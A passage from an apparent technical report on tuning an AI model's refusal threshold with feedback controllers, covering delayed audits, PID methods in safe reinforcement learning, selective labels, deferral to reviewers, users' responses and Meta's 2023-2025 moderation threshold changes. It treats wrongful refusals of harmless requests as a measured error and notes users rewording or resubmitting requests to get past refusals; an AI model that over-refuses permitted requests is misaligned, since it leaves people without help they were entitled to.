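Waiting for more evidence before making a correction does less harm when feedback is prompt. Xu (2026), in *PID-Gated Continual Prompt Adaptation Under Noisy Feedback*, tested waiting in controllers that rewrite a model's prompt instead of adjusting a number. In one task, the model had to follow a hidden colour rule that reversed three times in 120 steps, and 10% of the feedback was wrong. A "proportional" gate allowed a rewrite after any reported error. An "integral" gate waited until a running sum of recent errors passed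 a threshold, and reset the sum after each rewrite. Accuracy was about 90% with either gate, but the integral gate called the rewriting model half as often (10 times against 20). The integral gate also did at least as well as the proportional gate when the model had to track a smoothly moving number. Feedback in these tests arrived at every step, so the loop could tolerate some waiting. A third gate, which tried each new prompt and restored the old one if errors rose, used the fewest calls but reached only 83% accuracy on the colour task.

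### Delayed corrections among language models

Itkin's equations describe groups of language-model agents that debate an answer while verifiers correct them some rounds late. When the agents' messages and the verifiers' corrections have the same delay, the equations reduce to the assistant's equation, with the combined strength of both influences in place of γk. Whether real language models behave anything like this is an open question.

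In the more successful of two recent tests, three agents estimated answers to eight numerical questions. After each round, a program gave each agent a suggestion equal to the agent's current estimate minus half its error from some rounds earlier. The prompt told agents to follow the suggestion and their peers' estimates, and to use no outside knowledge. Itkin compared a delay of zero with a delay of five rounds. The limit on the correction strength is 2 with no delay and 0.285 with the five-round delay, so the strength of 0.5 should be stable in the first case and unstable in the second.

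Itkin ran each question three times with each of six models from Qwen, Mistral, Microsoft and Google. For Qwen3.6-35B, the typical variation in the group's error was 4.8 times as large with the longer delay, and it increased on all eight questions. Four other models showed the same pattern, and all five results remain significant after correcting for testing six models. In these five models, at least 96% of runs with the longer delay clearly overshot the true answer in both directions, compared with at most 4% of runs without delay. For the sixth model, Mistral-Nemo-12B, the increase could more plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.07).

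The five-of-six result warrants caution because it comes from an exploratory analysis of all runs. The original plan counted only runs in which the estimates moved by a minimum amount. Two models had no such runs at the shorter delay, so the planned comparison is impossible for them. Three of the other four still showed an increase that chance would rarely produce, before any correction for multiple tests. Itkin also found an indexing mistake in the code, which had labelled delays of zero and five rounds as one and six. The mistake doesn't affect the main contrast, but it led Itkin to withdraw a claim that the loop was stable only when both gain and delay were small, since a strong correction with no delay is also stable.

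The more basic limitation is that the program imposed the correction rule and the agents were prompted to follow it. The test therefore shows that language models can pass on a delayed correction faithfully enough to overshoot, but not that ordinary fact-checking follows such a rule. Each run also recorded only 22 states, about one full swing at this delay, which is too little to tell whether the swings grow or shrink.

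The second test used real fact-checking and was inconclusive. In September 2026, Itkin ran 400 factual questions with three agents, four scripted peers that always gave wrong answers, and a verifier that was another copy of the same model. The verifier saw reference evidence and based its corrections on either the current answers or those from five rounds earlier, to test whether the share of agents giving wrong answers fluctuated more with the longer delay. But agents often declined to answer, which left nothing to score as true or false, and only 18 of the 400 questions had complete scores in the second half of both runs. Depending on how the missing scores are filled in, the average change in fluctuation is between −0.21 and +0.21 on one set of 200 questions and between −0.14 and +0.13 on the other, so even the direction of the effect is unknown.

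### Proportional and derivative terms in training

Much better evidence of oscillation comes from training. In safe reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to earn rewards while keeping some cost, such as collisions, under a limit. A common method subtracts λ times the cost from the reward and adjusts the penalty weight λ as training proceeds:

λ(t+1) = λ(t) + K · (cost(t) − limit), with λ never below 0

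*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) pointed out that this is integral control. Here the lag comes mostly from the agent, which needs many training steps to respond to a new penalty. In a task with a simulated four-legged robot, the cost repeatedly overshot its limit, and λ lagged the cost by a quarter of a cycle.

Stooke and colleagues made λ the sum of this integral term, a proportional term, and a derivative term that responded only to rises in cost. The proportional term damped the swings at all four cost limits they tried on this robot, and rewards stayed high. The derivative term raised the penalty before the cost reached the limit, which removed the overshoot.

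They also found that raising the integral gain made the swings smaller, the opposite of what happens to the assistant. This is because λ changes the direction in which the agent's behaviour is moving, whereas θ sets the assistant's behaviour directly. The agent's equations are those of a weight on a spring. A higher integral gain stiffens the spring, which makes the swings smaller and faster, and the proportional term adds friction. With a high integral gain, however, λ jumped between extremes and the agent earned less reward. An operator therefore needs to know whether the controller's output sets the behaviour or changes its direction before deciding whether to raise or lower the gain.

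Later results are mixed. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID control and the plain integral rule, even after considerable tuning. In *CSPO* (2026), by Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, PID control did much better than the integral rule on two simulated running and hopping tasks. But on a navigation task where both kept costs at or near the limit, PID control earned a reward of 6.4 and the integral rule earned 21.8. Both papers used PID control only as a baseline for a competing method, so its gains may not have been ideal. But needing ideal gains is a weakness. When *LOCU* (2026) applied PID control to several linked constraints at once, only a narrow range of gains kept costs steadily near their limits. This would matter to an operator with separate targets for wrongful refusals and harmful answers.

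Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, argue that PID control still reacts too late. Their controller continually estimates how everything except the penalty is affecting the cost, and adjusts λ to cancel that effect. On a driving task, costs exceeded the limit in 81% of training under the integral rule, 72% under PID control and 47% under the new method, although results varied a lot between runs. Part of the improvement came from starting with the current cost as the target and tightening it gradually, which avoids a large initial error. An operator starting with 9% wrongful refusals could do the same by aiming for 8%, then 7%, and so on down to 5%.

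Training methods for language models have only partly adopted these ideas. According to *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026), standard methods for training on human feedback under constraints still adjust λ in the direction of the violation, which is plain integral control. *EntroPIC* (2025) adds a proportional term for controlling entropy, a measure of how varied a model's outputs are. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the loop with a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost exceeds the limit. Because this penalty is fixed, it can't overcorrect in response to its own delayed effects, but someone has to choose the right size in advance.

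In *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), Gao, Zhang and colleagues at the Chinese delivery company Meituan use a PID controller to train a customer-service model to resolve complaints without giving away too much compensation. Their formula adds all three terms to the previous λ instead of computing λ afresh. The term they call proportional therefore acts as an integral term, as in conformal PID control, and their "integral" term is a sum of sums. If the code matches the formula, this double sum lags by a further quarter of a cycle and makes overshoot more likely unless its gain is very small.

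### Lower gain, damping and prediction

The assistant's operator can always restore stability by lowering γ, but this also slows correction. With k at 0.5 and a seven-day delay, the loop is stable for any γ below 0.418, and a γ of about 0.098 avoids overshoot. At 0.098, the controller needs about 34 days to remove nine tenths of a sudden error. A month of excess wrongful refusals may be tolerable, but a month of excess harmful answers probably isn't, so the operator might prefer to change θ by hand in the second case.

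A proportional term helps the assistant less than it helped Stooke and colleagues' robots. The assistant's θ takes effect at once and the only lag is in the audit, so the proportional term uses the same old data as the integral term. With a seven-day delay and a proportional gain of 0.3/k, the limit on γk rises only from 0.209 to about 0.229, so the loop with γk at 0.25 would still be unstable. A derivative term is riskier because it responds to the difference between two successive audits, which has a sampling error of about 2.2 points. Stooke and colleagues smoothed both terms to reduce noise, but smoothing adds delay.

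Predicting the delayed result attacks the problem more directly. Although the controller can't see today's error, it has a record of every change it has made to θ since the last audited day. It can therefore estimate what those changes have already achieved:

estimated error today = e(t−d) − k̂ · (θ(t) − θ(t−d))

Here k̂ is the operator's estimate of k. Engineers call this arrangement a Smith predictor. It differs from the scorecaster in conformal PID control, which forecasts changes from outside the loop. If k̂ is correct, the controller stops repeating corrections that haven't yet appeared in the audits. For the assistant with a seven-day delay and γ at 0.5, the controller does nothing for a week after a sudden rise to 6%, because the audits don't yet show the rise. It then removes a quarter of the remaining error every day without overshooting, and nine tenths of the original error is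 gone by about day 15.

The estimate needn't be very accurate. With the predictor, the loop's equation becomes:

e(t+1) = (1 − γk̂) · e(t) − γ(k − k̂) · e(t−d)

Errors die away if the absolute values of the two coefficients add up to less than 1. This condition holds for any fixed delay if k̂ is more than half of the true k and γk̂ is no more than 1. Overestimating k is therefore safer than underestimating it, because it only slows the controller down.

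### When the slope is unknown

These calculations treat k as a known constant, but in practice operators don't know k, and it changes over time. Measuring it by experiment is slow. If k is 0.5, raising θ by 0.01 lowers wrongful refusals by half a percentage point. With 200 audited requests a day, the operator would need about 76 days at each setting to measure that change with a standard error of a quarter of a percentage point. A change of 0.05 would need only about three days at each setting for the same relative precision, but it could let many more harmful requests through in the meantime. The operator can estimate k without an experiment by counting the wrongful refusals in past audits that scored just above θ, since raising θ slightly would have removed them. This method assumes that users will keep sending the same requests, but their responses to the assistant can also change k.

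The slope k also depends on θ. If many harmless requests score around 0.8, k might be 0.5 at one setting of θ and 1 at another. With γ at 0.5, that doubling reduces the longest stable delay from five days to two. A new model can change the whole relationship between threshold and errors, so a gain that suited the old model may not suit the new one. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) compares six models for deciding when to offer a user help, and the threshold that gave a 2% false-alarm rate differed more than threefold between them.

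Belouadah and colleagues propose a training method that addresses this by scaling each correction to the local slope. Applied to the assistant, the method would set γ to α/k̂, so that each update removes a chosen share, α, of the measured error. The controller would take smaller steps where w is more sensitive to θ. However, the method depends on good estimates of the slope, and they leave delayed and noisy cost signals to future work.

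A nonlinear loop can begin to swing at nearly the same gain as a linear one. Itkin simulated a network in which corrections level off as errors grow. For delays of one, two and three rounds, swings first appeared at the next gain tested above the linear prediction, which was 1.7% higher. But the simulation had a known slope, a fixed delay and mild nonlinearity. User complaints may arrive after an hour or a month, and Itkin notes that random delays need a separate analysis. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) gives stability conditions for a broader class of nonlinear systems, but describes them as conservative and notes that the quantities they require may be hard to establish for language models.

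When the slope estimate can't be trusted, a wide margin is the practical choice. If an operator sets γ from the table's last column using its best guess for the slope k, the loop stays stable until the true slope is about four times that guess. The same margin covers delays that are longer than expected, but smaller errors can exhaust it if both occur together. If the slope is twice the guess and audits take a little over twice as long as expected, the swings begin to grow.

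## How the controller shapes its own record

The last two sections treated the record as a fair, if sometimes late or noisy, account of the assistant's performance. But the refusal threshold θ also determines which outcomes anyone can observe and changes what users send next. Both effects can make the record misleading in ways that more data from the same loop won't correct.

### What a refusal hides

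If the assistant answers a request and harm follows, somebody may report it, but if it refuses, nobody finds out what an answer would have led to. Statisticians call outcomes "selective labels" when the decision itself determines whether they can be observed. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022), a research poster from the fraud-detection company Feedzai, gives bail, lending and fraud decisions as examples. In lending, a bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

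The auditors in the running example only partly solve this problem. They read a refused request and judge whether the assistant should have answered it, but they don't see what would have happened if it had. For example, a farmer and a poisoner can ask about pesticide doses in the same words, so the auditors can't tell from the wording which of them sent the request.

Selective labels can make a mistake permanent. Suppose the assistant estimates each topic's harm rate from its past answers and stops answering a topic when the estimate exceeds 10%. If a topic's true rate is 2%, there is about a 17% chance that at least one of the first nine answers is harmful, which is enough to push the estimate over the limit. The assistant then refuses the topic, gets no new outcomes and never revises the estimate. The opposite mistake tends to correct itself, because if early luck makes a dangerous topic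 look safe, the assistant keeps answering and harmful outcomes eventually appear in the record.

The integral controller for harmful answers doesn't get stuck like this. Every refusal raises θ slightly, so an assistant that refuses everything will loosen until it answers something. The controller also doesn't need labels for refused requests, because a refused request can't produce a harmful answer. Its guarantee on the long-run average holds even though only answered requests are labelled, but the controller can test a new threshold only by answering real users.

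That guarantee also limits harmful answers as a share of all requests, while the operator may care about their share of the answers given. With a 1% target, if an assistant answers only 5% of requests, 20% of its answers could be harmful.

### Guarantees from answered requests alone

Limiting the share of answers that are harmful is much harder. If the assistant answered the same requests with the same results in two worlds, its logs would be identical even if all the requests it refused were harmless in the first world and harmful in the second. Any rule that relies only on the log would therefore act the same way in both. Starting to answer the refused requests would do harm in the second world, while never answering them would mean continuing to refuse harmless requests in the first. Earlier outcomes don't show which world the assistant is in if the traffic can change arbitrarily, because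 questions that were harmless last month might now come from different people.

Kotte gives a formal version for systems that either emit an output or abstain. Suppose the system gets error feedback only on outputs it emits, and the inputs can change in any way. Kotte states that no procedure that emits anything can then guarantee, at a fixed confidence level, that the error rate among its emitted outputs will never exceed the target. In the proof, an adversary waits for the first emitted output and makes it wrong, so the error rate at that point is 100%. Strictly, a procedure could still keep the guarantee if its chance of ever emitting anything were no larger than the permitted chance of failure.

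The proof doesn't depend on the missing labels. Even a system that learned the right answer to every input would learn it only after emitting the output, so the same adversary would defeat it. Kotte presents full feedback as the solution and describes a monitor that uses it, but the monitor's guarantee limits a less demanding quantity, the average expected risk of all inputs that score above a threshold, including those on which the system abstained. The two-world example therefore shows the harm of selective labels better than the proof does.

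Kotte's experiments don't add much support. They include an adaptive rule that emits an output when its reliability score is at least λ:

λ(t) = λ(t−1) + γ · (α − eff(t))

Here eff(t) is the observed error if the system emitted an output and 0 if it abstained. An error above the target α makes the bracket negative and lowers λ, so the system emits more after making mistakes, which is positive feedback. The appendix pseudocode and a theorem about what Kotte calls the "implemented update" have the same sign, so the sign doesn't look like a typo in one equation.

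The results also fit a reversed sign in the adaptive rule. Kotte set the threshold on one dataset and then ran the system on another, moving, for example, from news articles to social media posts. The error rate among emitted outputs exceeded its 10% target in 14 of 16 transfers. In eight of the 16, the adaptive rule abstained on at most 10% of inputs and made errors on 39% to 67% of all inputs. A rule with the right sign should have abstained more until errors fell to about 10% of all inputs. If the reversed rule happens to begin with few errors, it keeps raising λ until it emits almost nothing, so it can also appear to work.

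A fixed threshold also missed the target in 14 of the 16 transfers, which suggests that the misses came from the models' high error rates on the new datasets, between 40% and 84%. Even if it could identify every wrong output, a system with a 40% error rate would have to abstain on a third of inputs to get down to 10%, and one with an 84% error rate would have to abstain on 82%. The full-feedback monitor had no violations on these transfers, but it abstained on nearly every input. The 14 failures are therefore very weak evidence about the effect of partial feedback.

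### A weaker guarantee that works

Other researchers have obtained guarantees from partial feedback by setting less demanding goals. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2024), in *Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback*, consider a search tool that returns a set of documents, where the user can identify the right document only if it is in the set. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) distinguishes this from bandit feedback, where the system proposes a single answer and learns only whether it was right. Ge and colleagues' method assumes that cases are drawn independently from an unchanging source. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) drops that assumption.

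The closest match to the assistant is the method in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025). A language model answers a question if its confidence score reaches a threshold and otherwise replies that it doesn't know. Users rate only the answers they receive, with a thumbs up or down. The method keeps a weight for each of many possible thresholds, picks a threshold at random in proportion to the weights, and then lowers the weights of thresholds that would have done badly.

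One rating gives information about many thresholds. If the model answers with a confidence of 0.8, every threshold at or below 0.8 would have led to the same answer, so the rating applies to all of them. If it abstains, every threshold above the score would also have led it to abstain. Thresholds that would have led to the opposite decision keep their weights for that round. Lee and colleagues call this sharing of feedback between thresholds "feedback unlocking", and it reduces their error bound to the same order as that of a system with full feedback.

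The excess errors, those beyond the permitted share of answers, provably grow no faster than the square root of the number of questions. The proof compares the method with a threshold so high that the model always abstains and so never gives a wrong answer. The method penalizes errors so heavily that doing much worse than this threshold would violate its general performance bound.

Lee and colleagues concede that keeping the excess at or below zero "cannot generally be guaranteed". Their result is compatible with Kotte's proposition, because an excess of one error after the first answer is harmless if it then grows slowly. The bound is less useful for a model that rarely answers. Ignoring constants, it allows 100 excess errors over 10,000 questions, which adds one percentage point to the error rate if the model answers every question and 20 points if it answers 500.

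### Sending uncertain cases to reviewers

A system can also get labels by sending cases to people. When the system learns which cases to send, researchers call this learning to defer. The usual method trains on a fixed dataset with a human judgement for every case and, according to Feedzai's poster, "cannot deal with selective labels". Newer versions learn during operation from the cases reviewers have finished.

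*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) models moderation when there are too many posts for people to review. In 2023, Facebook had about 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts a month for each reviewer. In the paper's model, software is given only a post's type, such as text or video. It decides whether to keep or remove the post, whether to queue it for human review, and which queued post a reviewer should read next. The reviewer discovers whether the post is harmful and reverses the software's decision if it was wrong, but posts outside the queue never get a label.

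First suppose the software knows how harmful each type tends to be. For a post of type k, let r be the expected loss per period under the better of the two automatic decisions, and let ℓ be the number of periods for which the post matters. Their algorithm sends the post to review if:

β · r · ℓ ≥ Q

Here Q is the number of posts of that type already waiting, and β is a constant, 1/√(Kℓmax), where K is the number of types and ℓmax is the longest lifetime. The left side represents the loss a review could avoid, and the right side represents the delay another post would add to the queue. When a reviewer is free, the algorithm picks the type with the largest product of queue length and review speed.

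Lykouris and Weng compare this with an idealised policy that has the same review capacity but no waiting time. Their algorithm's average extra loss, or regret, grows with the square root of ℓmax, and they prove that no deterministic policy can improve on that growth in general. With any fixed admission threshold, regret can grow in direct proportion to ℓmax, so lifetimes 100 times longer can raise it a hundredfold rather than tenfold. Sending every post to review does not solve the problem either, because if one post arrives per period and a review takes two periods on average, the queue grows until most posts expire before anyone reads them.

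Usually the software has to learn r from past reviews. A standard approach is to be optimistic and assume that a review will be as valuable as the data plausibly allow. This favours types with few labels, which normally ensures that the software learns about them. Lykouris and Weng show how this approach can fail. In one simulation, half the posts of one type (call them texts) were harmful and lived for 10,000 periods, while 95% of the other type (videos) were harmful but lived for only 1,000. The rule above allowed no more than eight videos to wait at once, and the queue of texts was always longer, so the reviewers never reached a video. With no labels for videos, the software estimated their average harm at zero and kept them all online.

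Their solution is a second queue that holds at most one post, which reviewers always take first. A post can enter this queue if the existing labels leave serious doubt about whether its type is harmful on average. In the simulation, the software soon learned to remove the videos. The learning version adds a term to the regret bound, but that term shrinks over time, so the labels add little regret in the long run. However, the analysis assumes that reviewers are always right and that each type's harm distribution never changes.

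*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) applies similar ideas to language models. Its system either sends a model's answer to the user or passes the question to a queue of experts, and it learns whether the model was right only when it passes the question on. The dangerous mistake here is to overestimate the model. If the first few reviewed answers happen to be correct, the system may start accepting similar answers without review, cutting off the feedback that would have corrected the overestimate. In the paper's tests, a version that used the plain average of past results had this problem.

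Saketos and colleagues avoid it with a pessimistic estimate of the model's accuracy at each confidence level. In their tests, which ran for 100,000 questions, a level with 20 correct answers out of 20 gets an estimate of 0.50, and one with 50 out of 50 gets 0.76. With the costs they chose, experts may have to review about 40 questions at a level with a perfect record before the system accepts the model's answers there. The system also defers less when the queue is long. Exploring therefore mainly takes up the experts' time, while the questions the system is unsure about get correct answers.

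The method was most useful when the model's confidence was misleading. On a set of medical exam questions, the 4-billion-parameter model was right only 79% of the time when all 20 of its sampled answers agreed. On these questions, systems that took the agreement rate as the true accuracy had 20 to 65 times the regret of the best learning method. On two sets of maths problems, where agreement was more informative, trusting it worked about as well as the standard version of the learning method. But once the system trusts a confidence level completely, it gets no more labels for answers at that level, so the record won't show it if the model later gets worse.

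### Why a queue differs from a fixed delay

When auditors work through a queue, every extra case sent to them makes later ones wait longer, so the controller's own decisions change the delay in its feedback loop. With a fixed delay of three days, an operator can send an extra case without postponing any other result.

Suppose the assistant's auditors stop sampling and instead review every complaint about a refusal. They can handle 200 complaints a day, but traffic changes and 240 start arriving. The backlog grows by 40 a day, which adds a fifth of a day to the wait. After a month, results take six days, long enough to make the loop with γk at 0.25 unstable even though the gain has not changed. Complaints are also most common when the assistant is too strict, so the delay grows when recent information is most important for correcting it.

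Lykouris and Weng make the problem manageable by limiting the queue. If reviewers take similar posts in order of arrival and at most 50 can wait, then when a new post arrives, only some of the 50 before it can still lack labels. The variable delay then hurts learning no more than a fixed delay of 50 posts would. The assistant's operator could do something similar by drawing a random sample of 200 complaints a day, which would keep the delay constant but leave the other 40 unread.

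### Getting the missing outcomes

The most direct way to learn whether answering refused requests would do harm is to answer a random sample of them. Suppose the assistant would otherwise refuse 10,000 requests a day and the operator has it answer 1% of them. If answering would do harm in 20% of cases, one day's data would give an estimate of that rate with a standard error of four percentage points, but about 20 of the 100 answers would be harmful. Halving the standard error would take 400 answers, about 80 of them harmful.

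A bank that lends to a few applicants it would normally reject mostly risks its own money, but when the assistant answers a dangerous request, the victim may never have used it or agreed to an experiment. Answering at random might be acceptable for requests for crude jokes, but no responsible operator would give out weapons instructions as an experiment. An operator could restrict the experiment to mild categories and to scores just above θ, where the results would also help measure the slope k. For the worst categories, the record will never contain the outcomes of refused requests, so the operator has to set the threshold on other grounds.

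Random answers also reward persistence. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of being answered, someone who submits the same request 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. Making the random choice once per account and topic would reduce this problem, though people can open several accounts.

Auditing refusals offline avoids most of the danger. The model writes an answer that nobody outside the company receives, and reviewers judge whether sending it would have been acceptable. This exposes reviewers to unpleasant material and lets them read requests that users may have thought private. It also relies on reviewers' opinions in place of an unknown outcome, and consistent mistakes in those opinions will move θ. If 8% of all requests are correct refusals and reviewers call a tenth of those wrongful, the measured rate of wrongful refusals is 0.8 percentage points too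 high. A controller that holds the measured rate at 5% therefore holds the true rate at about 4.2%, which makes the model answer more harmful requests.

Lykouris and Weng object that reserving some reviewers for offline labelling wastes capacity, because a separate team can't help when the main queue is busy. That seems right if the aim is to make good decisions about individual posts. But a controller with a 5% target needs the share of all traffic that is harmful, which a random audit can estimate. The share among reviewed posts is a poor guide to it, because the algorithm picks posts that are uncertain or costly. An operator probably needs both kinds of review, with the random sample kept small and permanent so that the operator can detect later changes.

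### When users respond

Even complete labels would describe only the requests people sent under the current threshold. Users who are refused may rephrase the request, drop the topic or switch to another service, and each of these choices changes what the controller measures next.

Suppose the rate of wrongful refusals is 5%, and nurses account for half of them. The nurses gradually learn which wordings get through, and the rate falls to 2.5%. The controller responds as it would if the assistant had become too permissive, lowering θ until the rate is back at 5%. This doubles wrongful refusals for everyone else. If the nurses had instead given up and left, the measured rate would have fallen by about as much and the controller would have responded in the same way, so an operator who looks only at the rate can't tell whether the nurses are getting help or have left.

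*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave the standard mathematical treatment of models that change the data they are meant to predict. For example, a bank that expects borrowers to default may charge them higher interest, which makes default more likely. Suppose the default rate is 4% plus half the rate the bank predicted. If the bank first predicts 4%, 6% of borrowers default. It retrains and predicts 6%, and 7% default. The next round gives 7.5%, and the rate keeps rising towards 8%. At 8%, the prediction matches the resulting default rate, so retraining no longer changes it. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable.

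Their main theorem says when repeated retraining reaches such a point. It uses three quantities:

- ε, the most that the data can shift for each unit change in the model's parameters
- L, the most that the slope of the loss can change for each unit shift in the data
- m, the least upward curvature of the loss as the parameters vary

Retraining converges to a single stable point from any start if εL/m is below 1.

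To see why, suppose two models differ by a distance x. The data they produce differ by at most εx, so the slopes of the loss curves for the two datasets differ by at most Lεx. The best model for each dataset is at the bottom of its curve, where the slope is zero. Because the slope rises at a rate of at least m, changing it by Lεx shifts the bottom by at most (εL/m)x. In the bank's case, the loss is half the squared error, so L and m are both 1, and ε is 0.5. Each round of retraining therefore at least halves the distance between any two starting models, so they all converge to the same model.

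If the ratio is 1 or more, retraining may never settle. Perdomo and colleagues simulated credit scoring in which applicants changed some of their details to get a better score. Retraining settled quickly when these changes were small and failed to settle when they were large.

Smaller updates can stop errors from growing when people respond too strongly against a prediction, but they only slow the growth when people respond too strongly in line with it. Suppose that each extra 100 cars in a traffic forecast persuades 120 drivers to avoid the road. Every retraining then overshoots, and the error changes sign and grows by 20%. If the operator moves only halfway to the newly trained model, each error is a tenth the size of the one before. If the forecast instead attracted 120 drivers, moving halfway would still make the error grow by 10% per round, rather than 20%.

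A stable model can also be a bad one. Suppose an assistant receives 1,000 harmless and 50 harmful chemistry questions every day, and refuses a topic if more than 10% of its requests are harmful. If it starts by answering chemistry questions, about 5% are harmful, so it keeps answering. If it starts by refusing them, most of the harmless users might give up while the malicious ones keep trying. If that leaves 50 questions of each kind, half are harmful, so the retrained model keeps refusing. Each policy fits the traffic it produces, so both are stable. The convergence theorem doesn't apply here, because it allows only one stable point.

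*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) stresses that stable models can be far from optimal, and gives conditions under which an operator can search directly for the model that performs best after users respond. The operator needs information about how users respond, and usually has to try different models on them to get it. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) compares releasing a model after every small update with making several updates before each release, and finds that either can be better depending on how strongly people react. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2022) extends the theory to cases where people adapt gradually, so today's data also depend on earlier models.

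### What users' responses do to stability

The assistant's controller makes small corrections instead of retraining from scratch, but users' responses still affect its stability through the slope k. When γ and k are both 0.5, γk is 0.25. The loop is stable because this is below 0.445, the limit when audits take three days. If a change in traffic pushes wrongful refusals up to 6%, the rate drops to about 4.6% on day 10, rises to 5.1% on day 19 and then settles.

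Now suppose that every user who is wrongly refused tries again, and the assistant refuses half of those attempts too. Each original refusal then becomes two on average. Raising θ prevents both the first refusal and the ones that would have followed it, so k roughly doubles and γk rises to about 0.5, which exceeds the limit. After the same rise to 6%, the rate drops to about 3.8% on day 8, climbs to 6.5% on day 15 and falls to 3.2% on day 22, with each swing larger than the last.

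The operator could easily miss the change in k. Counting past refusals that scored just above θ would leave out many of the repeat attempts, because users had reworded them and so changed their scores. A three-day experiment might also be too short to show a response that takes weeks to spread, such as when people share advice on which wordings work. The operator would then choose a gain that works in the test but becomes too high later.

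People's reactions can also weaken k or reverse its sign. When the assistant becomes more permissive, people may bring it more borderline requests. If raising θ by 0.01 prevents 0.5 percentage points of wrongful refusals but attracts requests that add 0.3, the controller still works, but more slowly. If the new requests add 0.6, raising θ makes the measured problem worse. The controller then keeps raising θ until the requests stop coming or θ reaches its limit.

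## Telling loop oscillation from outside shocks and policy changes

Most of the swings described so far came from equations, simulations or controlled tests, where the cause was known. The cause is harder to identify in a live service. A war, a new policy or a change in how reviewers label posts can cause the same rise and fall that commentators call an overcorrection when a company tightens its filters, then loosens them after users complain. The right remedy depends on the cause, since lowering the gain steadies a loop that overreacts to its own corrections but only slows the response to a war.

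### A test with four conditions

A history is good evidence of loop oscillation if it meets four conditions:

1. The rule stayed the same throughout.
2. Corrections took effect late, so the controller kept pushing after the error had gone.
3. The measured quantity overshot its target, and later overshot it in the other direction.
4. No outside cause is enough to explain the swings.

An outside shock can start an oscillation without causing all of its later swings. In the earlier example with a seven-day delay, a change in traffic pushed wrongful refusals from 5% to 6%, after which they fell to 3.6% and rose to 6.8%. The traffic change alone can't explain the 6.8%, which is further from the target than the 6% it produced.

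The length of a swing also helps identify its cause. The delay formula derived earlier gives swings of about a month for daily updates with a week's delay. If refusals rise and fall every seven days instead, weekends are the more likely cause. A committee that meets quarterly and works from figures one quarter old would produce swings of about 18 months, so two years of quarterly reports would show little more than one full swing.

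The requirement that the rule stay unchanged is hard to meet, because people revise their rules all the time. If a team revises its rule, its loop may still oscillate, but an outsider can't separate the effects of delay from those of the revisions.

### Meta's filters in October 2023

After Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, 2023, hateful comments surged on Instagram. Meta's automatic filters had needed 80% confidence to hide a comment, and Meta lowered that threshold to 40% across the region. As with the assistant's θ, a lower threshold is stricter. Hateful comments kept appearing, especially from the Palestinian territories, so Meta lowered the threshold again, to 25%, but only there. *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* (Purnell, Schechner and Horwitz, 2023) reported the changes in the *Wall Street Journal*, and the figures come from Ynetnews' summary of that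 article, *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*.

The first threshold cut was a response to an outside shock, since comments in the region had increased five- to tenfold. The second looks more like feedback, with a target (the results in neighbouring countries), a measured error and a correction. A Meta spokesperson said that more Palestinian comments broke the rules, so the company had to lower the threshold further to match the results elsewhere. But the episode fails the test for oscillation, because both changes lowered the threshold and neither article describes the filters overshooting and Meta then loosening them.

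The Meta case does show what can go wrong when a controller measures only one kind of error. Counting the bad comments that still got through would not reveal the harmless ones that the filter had hidden. If the scores were accurate probabilities, a comment that scored exactly 25% would have had a three-in-four chance of being harmless. Purnell and colleagues say that Meta's tools struggled with the Palestinian Arabic dialect, so the scores may have been least reliable where the threshold was lowest.

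Two rulings by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, describe changes to a separate setting, the confidence needed to remove a post automatically. *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel* reports that Meta lowered it under the rules on hate speech, incitement and bullying, and *Al-Shifa Hospital* describes a similar change for graphic content. Meta called these measures temporary, but by December 11, 65 days after the attack, it had not restored the old thresholds.

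The Al-Shifa case also shows why the mistakes might not have reached the record. In November, Meta's software removed a video of dead and injured people outside a Gaza hospital. The user appealed, and the software rejected the appeal because its classifiers labelled the video a violation with high confidence. When the Oversight Board took up the case, Meta concluded that it should not have removed the video. A controller that counted successful appeals would have recorded this removal as correct, because the same kind of system that made the mistake also decided the appeal.

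### Meta's move towards fewer removals

In January 2025, Meta instead raised the thresholds of its automated systems, switched off some that made too many mistakes, and in some cases required several layers of review before removing a post. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) explains that the company was removing millions of items a day in December 2024 and estimated that one or two in every ten removals might have been mistakes.

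Mistakes in the United States had halved by the end of March and were down by more than 75% by August, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). Worldwide precision, the share of removals that were correct, improved less. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put it at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, and its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put it at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram by the middle of 2026.

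These figures are compatible, partly because they cover different places and partly because the number of mistakes can fall much more than the error rate. Suppose a company makes 100 removals, 15 of them wrong, and then cuts its removals to 40 and its mistakes by 75%. It now makes 3.75 mistakes, or 9.4% of removals, so precision has risen only from 85% to about 91%. Meta removed less in many categories after January 2025, so some of the fall in mistakes came from acting less often.

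To track the opposite error, Meta estimates prevalence, the share of content views that go to posts breaking its rules. Most categories hardly moved. The exception that looks most like an oscillation is violent and graphic content on Facebook:

| Quarter | Prevalence | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such posts, and work to reduce mistaken removals |
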